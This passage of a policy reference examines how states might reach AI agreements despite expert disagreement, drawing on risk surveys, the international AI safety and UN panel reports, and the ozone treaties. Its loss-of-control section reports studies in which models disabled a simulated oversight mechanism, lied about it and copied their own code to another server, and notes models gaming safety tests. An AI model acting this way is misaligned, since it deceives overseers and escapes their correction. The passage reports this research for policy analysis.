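# Routes to international AI agreements when experts disagree about catastrophic risk

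## What experts disagree about, and how states might agree anyway

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of a global disaster, up to human extinction. Some researchers worry that people might use AI to build weapons or to attack the computer systems that a society runs on. They also worry about loss of control, meaning that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. No catastrophe on that scale has happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a probability, and well-known scientists disagree widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, considers it effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts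 to find out why views differ so much.

Governments have to make decisions before experts settle their disagreement. Acting early may mean acting on weak evidence, while waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late, a problem the International AI Safety Report popularized as the "evidence dilemma". It is also hard for one government to act alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. International agreements are of interest for these reasons, but it is unclear whether states can reach any while their experts, and the leaders of the United States and China, see the danger so differently.

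Experts disagree about at least five separate questions that the usual summary, "no consensus," lumps together: how likely a catastrophe is, when it might happen, what mechanism would cause it, what counts as evidence, and what remedy would work. Two experts can agree on four of these and disagree on the fifth, and a treaty may need agreement on only one or two.

### How likely, and how soon

The best-known figures date from 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, surveyed 2,778 of them using several differently worded questions. The most quoted question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority of very high answers pulled up the mean. AI Impacts had invited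 about 20,000 researchers to take part. One who declined, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such questions themselves promote the idea that AI threatens human existence.

Newer studies define the outcome more precisely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. Participants rated 24 risks anonymously, saw each other's reasons, and could revise their ratings over three rounds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a regular survey of the same name (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with 339 experts. The survey also includes "superforecasters", people with outstanding records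 in forecasting contests. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In an older experiment, from April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and argument.

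| Survey | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023, worried group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023, sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
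| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, slow progress | AI-related death of over 10% of humanity within a five-year period | Median 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, rapid progress | AI-related death of over 10% of humanity within a five-year period | Median 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |

The 21.5% from the Delphi study and the 1% or less from LEAP both refer to the years up to 2030, but they hardly conflict because they use very different thresholds for harm. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, whereas a series of cyberattacks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. When the Forecasting Research Institute lowered its own threshold to an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%. Much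 of the apparent dispute over likelihood is therefore about which threshold to use, and another part is about how fast AI will advance.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists selection and framing among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Before a Harvard event on AI and extinction, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. By contrast, in a University College London poll of more than 4,200 AI researchers from the summer of 2024, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw the reverse, Tech Brew (2025) reported. Only 3% named the existential threat as their greatest worry, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. That 3% is a share of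 respondents, not an estimate of the probability of extinction, and a researcher who puts that probability at 5% may still worry more about misinformation.

Experts still disagree when they use the same definition and date. The two groups from 2023 answered the same question, and their final estimates differed by a factor of more than 150.

Experts also disagree about timing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can outdo a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability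 before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. These answers date from April and May 2026 and may already be out of date. The experts expected that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, a group that tests AI systems, had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In September, the Anthropic researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and other leading researchers endorsed his warning (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

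Experts can also agree about when a technology will arrive but disagree about when it will become dangerous. In the 2023 experiment, both the worried group and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

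### By what mechanism, and on what evidence

Two experts who give the same probability may have different events in mind. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) mentions an unstoppable engineered disease, a nuclear war, and a machine that turns the Earth into paper clip factories. The LEAP forecasters, asked about the smaller harm event, most often expected AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by military systems, with deliberate weaponisation lower down. The difference matters to a negotiator because governments can target access and users if the danger is misuse, but have to look at which systems anyone builds at all if it is loss of control.

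Field found that experts' views on how AI might cause catastrophe fall into two clusters. In one, AI is a "controllable tool" that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves. In the other, it is an "uncontrollable agent" that will develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Among respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, and 51% agreed that such drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. On whether people can always turn an AI off, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on a five-point scale, close to total disagreement, while academics averaged 2.93, nearly neutral.

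Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek certain other things along the way, such as its own survival. People who knew the idea were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and the sample includes safety researchers, who are likely both to know the term and to take the risks seriously. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

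The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment is evidence against ignorance being the main cause of the disagreement. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk had gone from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments. The two groups disagreed partly about what kind of evidence to accept. The worried group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones. The sceptics distrusted long chains of reasoning about the future and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities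 would change their views.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift opinions most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can replicate on its own and avoid being shut down. The institute expected a top crux of this sort to close the gap by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Questions that mattered most to one side often mattered little to the other. The study had 22 participants, the worried half of them recruited through its funder and the effective altruism movement, and AI has changed a great deal since. Still, a government that waits for new evidence to bring the experts together will probably wait a long time.

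The two groups agreed more on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the probability at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%.

### What remedy would work

In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were overstated, so some respondents must hold both views. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

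"Slowing or stopping" can mean quite different things, however. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that all the companies and governments concerned should coordinate to halt the race outright. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools the world could use to slow AI development if it chose to. Even that drew criticism. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported experts' doubts about a slowdown and China's description of the campaign as a "Cold War tactic".

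Forecasters also differ on how much society will do without a treaty. Some LEAP panellists expect smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity. The experts in the Delphi study were less hopeful. They thought practical safeguards would reduce the harm, but for five of the 24 risks they still gave catastrophe more than a 10% chance within five years.

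### When a state signs

Political scientists have an account of why expert agreement helps treaties form. Haas (1992), in the introduction to an issue of *International Organization*, examined "epistemic communities", networks of experts with recognised knowledge of a problem. Ministers facing a technical question often do not know where their own country's interest lies. Specialists can explain what causes what, frame the issue, propose policies and identify "salient points for negotiation". If specialists in several countries give the same advice, their governments may come to want compatible things. But expert consensus does not always lead governments to agree. They accepted the main findings of climate science long ago and have argued ever since about who should pay. States can also sometimes reach agreement without expert consensus, because they can want the same agreement for different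 reasons.

A simple inequality makes the point concrete. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a state signs an agreement if

b + p·r·L > c

Here b is the benefit that does not depend on catastrophic risk, p is the state's own estimate of the probability of catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the agreement removes, L is the loss in a catastrophe, and c is what the state gives up by signing. Let L = 1000, r = 0.1 and c = 2, and leave b at zero for now. A sceptical state with p = 0.1% expects a gain of 0.001 × 0.1 × 1000 = 0.1, far below c, and stays out. A worried state with p = 10% expects a gain of 10 and signs. A state breaks even at p = 2%.

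Both values of p are plausible. The sceptics of 2023 ended at 0.12%, and the median LEAP expert gives 10% for 2100 if AI progress is rapid. If progress is slow, the median expert gives 2%, and would be indifferent on these numbers.

What a state would give up by signing is as open to dispute as the probability of catastrophe. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panellists associate rapid progress with over a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine cannot now eradicate, and with a ten-year jump in life expectancy. A state that believes this will see any delay as a large loss. The inequality also leaves out a lot, most importantly that r depends on who else signs. It is still useful because it shows that persuading sceptics about p is only one way to get them to sign.

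### Six routes to agreement

Each of the six routes works on a different part of the inequality, or on the same part by different means.

1. Agree on narrower findings. A narrow shared finding is a statement of fact that experts on both sides of the larger dispute accept, for instance that a certain AI system can find and exploit flaws in real software. It moves p, usually by a little. It may raise b as well, if the fact points to a harm that sceptics already care about.

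2. Agree that the risk is uncertain. A precautionary clause is treaty language saying that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection, or permitting protection despite it. This route replaces a single value of p with a range. Take a sceptical state that is 80% confident in its 0.1% but allows a 20% chance that the worried state's 10% is right. Its average p is then 2.08%, its expected gain 2.08, and it signs by a hair.

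3. Make commitments that evidence will trigger. A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated event or finding, the trigger, occurs. It lowers the expected c at the time of signing, since the state pays the full price only if the trigger arrives, and by then its p should have risen.

4. Justify the agreement by near-term harms, meaning damage from AI that is already happening or plainly about to, such as fraud or abusive imagery. This raises b. With the numbers above, the sceptical state signs as soon as b exceeds 1.9, and it never has to change its mind about catastrophe.

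5. Start with confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information or rules of conduct between rivals, meant to prevent misunderstanding and accidental conflict. They keep c low, and they carry some b of their own because no state wants a war by mistake. The drawback is that r may be low too.

6. Investigate together. In a joint investigation, rival parties plan or carry out scientific work together so that both accept the result. That can bring their values of p closer, though the worried state's estimate may be the one that moves. It can also raise r, if the scientists learn how to detect cheating.

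Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a trade dispute and a nuclear test ban: what the parties disputed at the time, what they agreed on instead, whether the agreement changed anyone's behaviour, and whether it led to a larger agreement. A signature alone is weak evidence of changed behaviour, because governments readily sign up to what they meant to do anyway. Some treaties are designed to lead to larger agreements. A framework convention, for example, sets aims and procedures first and leaves specific limits to later protocols. Other treaties stay at their first step for decades. For a danger that might arrive within a few years, the time it takes to reach a larger agreement matters as much as the text of the first one.

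## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI will become may still agree on what it can do today. Two international groups of scientists work on that assumption. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on the most capable AI systems. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations (UN) created in 2025. It has 40 experts and a wider brief that includes jobs, education and human rights. Both groups look for narrow shared findings and leave governments to decide what to do about them.

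### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The report goes back to the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The countries there, along with the European Union (EU) and the UN, agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Seventy-five experts contributed to an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). They wrote that a scientific consensus on the risks was "still being forged", so they would often not offer confident views.

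The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025. Its chair was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated its advisory panel. Canada chose its chief science adviser, and China chose Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly schedule, Bengio's team published two interim updates in late 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on 3 February 2026. They dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, where scientific understanding is weakest.

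Governments nominate the advisers, who give only technical feedback. Outside specialists, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups also comment on drafts, and the writers take up comments "where appropriate". The writing team has full discretion over the content, so no government can veto any of it, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it.

The report also does not need unanimity. Where experts disagree, the writers describe the disagreement in the text, usually as what "some experts" think and what others think, with references for each view. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any supporting government. Readers can therefore see that there is a dispute, but not which adviser or country took which side. The contributors come from both sides of the debate. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include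 Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten human existence, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey on extinction.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. This rule lets a government that opposes regulation nominate an adviser without committing itself to anything. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, said that policymakers should make it a priority to understand the situation "regardless of where you stand on various policy questions", China Daily reported.

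The United States withdrew its support for the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition listed the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is not among the 29 countries with advisers on the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that US officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or to international bodies in general. American researchers still helped to write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts.

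### What the experts state firmly and where they differ

The 2026 edition's findings on several risks are firmer than the interim version's. The table compares four of the edition's firm findings with its treatment of loss of control.

| Subject | What Bengio and colleagues state firmly | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI can find software flaws and write malicious code; criminals and state-linked attackers use it in their operations | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
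| Fraud and abusive imagery | People use AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent | How common and how severe these harms are |
| Biological weapons | AI can provide expert-level laboratory instructions | How far the difficulty of obtaining materials still stops people |
| Safety tests | AI models now more often recognise that they are in a test, and find loopholes in it | Whether developers can prevent this |
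| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas | Whether it will ever happen, how and when |

The first four findings describe what researchers can observe now. In one competition, for example, an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal with little human help) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The finding on loss of control also makes a firm claim about the present, but experts disagree about the part on the future, which matters most to a government.

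Bengio and colleagues define loss of control strictly, as scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, an AI would need capabilities such as deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down. It would also need a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, either because someone instructed it to or because it had learned the wrong goals in training. And people would have to deploy it with enough access and authority to do serious damage.

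Researchers have laboratory evidence on the first two conditions. In one study, they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In the same study, a model copied what it took to be its own code to a new server. But in such experiments the models usually fail in basic ways or get caught, and no system has combined all the necessary abilities over a long period in the real world.

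Experts can accept each of these results and still disagree about what will happen later. Bengio and colleagues write that opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence to determine whether today's behaviour will become a real danger.

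Some of these findings are more useful to a negotiator than others. The finding on cyberattacks raises b in the earlier inequality, because a state that dismisses extinction still wants to protect its banks and power stations. The laboratory results on loss of control may hardly change p, because worried experts read them as early signs while sceptics see artificial tests that the models mostly failed. Separating the three conditions is still useful, because states could discuss where to allow AI to operate without first agreeing on whether it will develop harmful goals.

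### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote the report to help governments with the evidence dilemma, which arises because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. They worry that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures.

Ordinary research delays account for part of the gap. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information, and test results are less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. A dangerous ability could go unnoticed until a product is in use.

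The 2026 edition was out of date within months. It used evidence from before December 2025 and reported that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By spring 2026, METR had measured the equivalent figure for Anthropic's Mythos preview at more than three hours. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes how Mythos and similar models affected software security. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

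Faster reporting shortens the delay but does not determine how much evidence is enough. That depends on how a government weighs the harm of a useless rule against the harm of a late one, which is a political judgement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made that judgement openly when the UN panel published its report, saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," according to UN News (2026). The scientists on the panel have no mandate to give such advice.

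### The UN panel

UN members decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. The UN General Assembly set the rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025). The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may not deal with military AI, which excludes some of the uses that worry governments most.

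The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United States did not request a vote on it, although it demanded one on a different text at the same meeting, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. On 12 February 2026, however, it forced a vote on the appointment of the panel's members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, alleging a conflict of interest through links with a state-owned bank.

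The US position on safety talks had hardened well before the vote. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025). The US refused to sign the International AI Safety Report within days of voting against the UN panel. Two of the panel's 40 members are American and two are Chinese, although of the two governments only China's accepts the panel.

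The panel elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs and published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months of work and more than 60 online meetings. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Many of the findings concern the distribution of AI. For instance, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. This distribution may matter more than the chance of extinction to the many governments without such resources.

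The UN panel is blunter about loss of control than Bengio and colleagues were in February. It wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more autonomy, and that existing oversight cannot manage this risk adequately. Different definitions may explain part of the difference, since the panel does not limit the term to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that ignores instructions for a few hours could count under the panel's looser meaning. The panel's mandate is to record disagreements as well as consensus, but its passages on loss of control leave out the dispute over likelihood that Bengio and colleagues described at length.

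Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies would be. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-leads the UN panel's report, and at least two of the panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. The panel also cites the safety report for the evidence dilemma.

Five days after the panel published its report, the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. All 193 UN members could take part, and the report was their common scientific starting point. But the resolution provides only for discussion and a summary by the co-chairs, so governments did not have to accept or reject any finding. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* counted the meeting among several that summer at which the US and China drew further apart. In September, the panel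 issued a brief on an incident involving an AI agent.

### A test with six authors

A two-day workshop in July 2025 shows what opponents can agree on when no government is involved. That April, two widely read essays had given rival accounts of the future. *AI 2027* described a rapid path to AI far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity did. At the workshop, people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

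The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors revised until it represented their views. In November they published the eleven-point statement in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The six agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably follow human intentions, and that current AI should not have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agree that companies should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their systems, and that governments should watch for any secret, rapid jump in capabilities.

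Some of this agreement required little compromise. All six accept that the world would not be "normal" if AI matching the best humans at almost everything arrived within a decade, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect that to happen. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for such AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The camps also differ on what to do about dangers that remain speculative. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the *AI 2027* side, rejects the idea that society can set such dangers aside as a separate, lower-priority category.

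The statement still goes further than either international report in one respect, because it contains joint policy proposals. Opponents who expect very different futures wanted some of the same rules. But this was a modest test of agreement, because there were only six authors, all volunteers, and none had to give up anything by signing. A government, by contrast, may think that accepting outside audits of its leading companies gives a rival an advantage.

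### Objections to the two bodies

A report that many experts must accept may end up containing only statements too weak for anyone to object to. The danger is greater when governments approve the wording. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, draws a comparison with the UN's climate panel. Governments approve the summaries of that panel's assessments, which take six or seven years, and have found it harder to agree on the text as climate change has become more political.

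Neither AI body needs governments to approve its wording, so both can publish quickly and report findings that some governments dislike. Formal approval is slow, but it makes it awkward for a government to later disown a finding it has approved.

A second objection is political capture. Oweke reports that during negotiations over the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in its administration and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to limit technology companies' involvement, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. In the panel's defence, members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and much of the relevant expertise is in industry, which produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Disclosing conflicts of interest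 is still a weak safeguard if nobody has settled what happens afterwards. The resolution left most of the panel's working procedures undecided, and in February the British delegate asked members to agree on and publish rules for handling evidence and differences of opinion.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". The OECD removed that phrase in 2023, and the EU's AI Act also left it out, though the Act still describes a system "designed" to have some autonomy. The UN panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio fears that laws based on this wording will overlook the people responsible for AI.

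Elsewhere in the report, the panel traces harm from AI-driven persuasion mainly to design and deployment decisions, as Salvaggio acknowledges, and notes that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. But legislators copy definitions more often than the discussion around them, as the path from the OECD to the AI Act illustrates. A treaty would need to name the companies and officials who must act, so a definition of AI that omits the people who make it is a poor starting point.

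### Whether any government has acted

It is hard to name a law, treaty clause or spending decision that a government adopted because of either report, though the UN report is only five months old. India's technology minister expressed the hope, in a foreword to the 2026 safety report, that it would help countries shape their national strategies. The clearest change in any government's conduct so far is the American withdrawal, and nothing suggests that a particular finding caused it.

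Narrow findings have changed what companies do, without anyone first settling the argument about extinction. In 2025 several developers tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and added safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of its skill at finding software flaws. But these companies controlled the products they tested and could act at once. A government that reads about the same findings in an international report still has to pass a law or persuade a rival to accept a limit.

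The UN process has no quick way to turn a finding into a rule. The panel's next annual report is due at the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The co-chairs of that meeting will consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas", which will then feed into a wider review of UN digital policy. Those understandings would be a first step towards a larger agreement, three and a half years after Bletchley, but would contain no limits on AI. The ozone treaties, by contrast, required governments to review their limits regularly using new scientific assessments.

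## The ozone treaties, 1985 to 1990

The ozone treaties are the best-known case of governments limiting a technology before the science was complete. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, drift up to that height, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1987, before anyone had established that CFCs had damaged the ozone layer, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out.

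### What scientists knew at each step

Governments adopted the first treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, on 22 March 1985. It committed them to research, information sharing and unspecified "appropriate measures", but it set no limit on any chemical. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows quotes a description of the outcome as "an agreement to disagree". The United States, Canada and the Scandinavian countries had banned CFC spray cans and wanted others to follow. France, West Germany and Britain, which had large CFC industries, doubted that there was a problem.

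The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) ran the negotiations for the Vienna Convention, a framework convention that appealed to sceptical governments because signing it required almost nothing of them. Worried governments got regular meetings, common research and a procedure for adopting protocols (Article 8 in UNEP's *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*). According to an expert interviewed for GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, the success of the protocol that followed made this two-step method a model for later environmental treaties.

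In May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen about 40% below its level in the 1960s. They suspected chlorine was the cause but had not proved it. The accepted theory predicted a slow decline over decades, not a sudden collapse every spring, and some scientists thought shifting winds or the solar cycle might be responsible.

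| Date | Event | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention: research, no cuts | A theory and computer models |
| May 1985 | *Nature* paper on the Antarctic ozone hole | A large loss with an unknown cause |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol: CFC cuts rising to 50% | Models agree on gradual future loss; cause of the hole still unproven |
| Autumn 1987 | First results of an Antarctic expedition | High chlorine levels and the deepest hole so far |
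| March 1988 | Report of the Ozone Trends Panel | CFCs and related gases cause the hole; ozone has also thinned over the northern hemisphere |
| June 1990 | London meeting: full phase-out by 2000 | First expert assessments under the Protocol |

### What the negotiators agreed on

Talks on a protocol began in December 1986. After a session in February 1987, European and American delegates went home with quite different predictions of how fast ozone would disappear. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, feared that governments would use the dispute as an excuse to do nothing, so UNEP invited modellers from both sides of the Atlantic to Würzburg in West Germany that April and had them run their models on identical assumptions.

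UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments* (1987) compares five models, whose estimates of ozone loss by 2050 agreed to within a factor of two. If most developed countries froze only the two main CFCs, the predicted loss was between 6.1% and 10.2%. If the whole world froze emissions of all the main chemicals, it was under 2%. The modellers acknowledged that their models handled the chemistry in similar ways and could all be wrong together, and that nobody had adequately checked any of them against the real atmosphere. The largest uncertainty was future CFC use.

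Tolba drew a bolder conclusion at the next session, in Geneva later that month, where he told delegates that they could no longer oppose regulation on the ground that scientists disagreed. A scientific group with a Soviet chairman then agreed on several narrower points, which UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) sets out. The group agreed that ozone responds to the total amount of chlorine and bromine in the upper atmosphere, and that each chemical has an "ozone-depleting potential", the damage a kilogram of it does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. It also agreed that two CFCs caused about 70% of the predicted loss, but that governments should regulate all the long-lived ones together, because manufacturers could otherwise switch to another that was nearly as harmful.

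The group's conclusions do not mention the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later told a Senate committee that the hole played only a small part because most scientists at the time considered it an anomaly, which did not fit the models and might have had natural causes (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Other measurements did little to support his case. Thirty years of records showed no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the available readings of ultraviolet light at ground level were falling. Benedick told his delegation never to exaggerate the science. The delegation argued from the models' forecast of gradual loss, so opponents could not defeat the treaty by offering another explanation for the hole.

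Benedick had reasons to present the treaty as an act of foresight. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* instead describes the negotiators as "spurred on" by the discovery of the ozone hole. Both accounts may be right, because the hole could have alarmed voters and ministers without being part of the scientific case. UNEP's papers from April 1987 support Benedick's account of the scientific advice the negotiators received. The Würzburg summary comes closest to discussing the hole when it warns that "unexpected and unexplained changes to the atmosphere may occur" and suggests that the protocol provide for a prompt response.

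### Why doubtful governments accepted cuts

Countries still disagreed about how much to cut, despite the agreement on the models. In Geneva the European Community offered a freeze followed by a 20% reduction, with further cuts depending on later reviews. Switzerland wanted a 50% cut within five years, Tolba wanted a complete phase-out by 2000, and the Soviet delegate preferred to start with modest measures that most countries could accept. Japan cited scientific uncertainty, warned that strict rules would keep countries out, and complained that it had not been invited to Würzburg. West Germany conceded that science had not established a strict causal link between CFCs and harm to health, but argued that proof would probably come too late to be useful.

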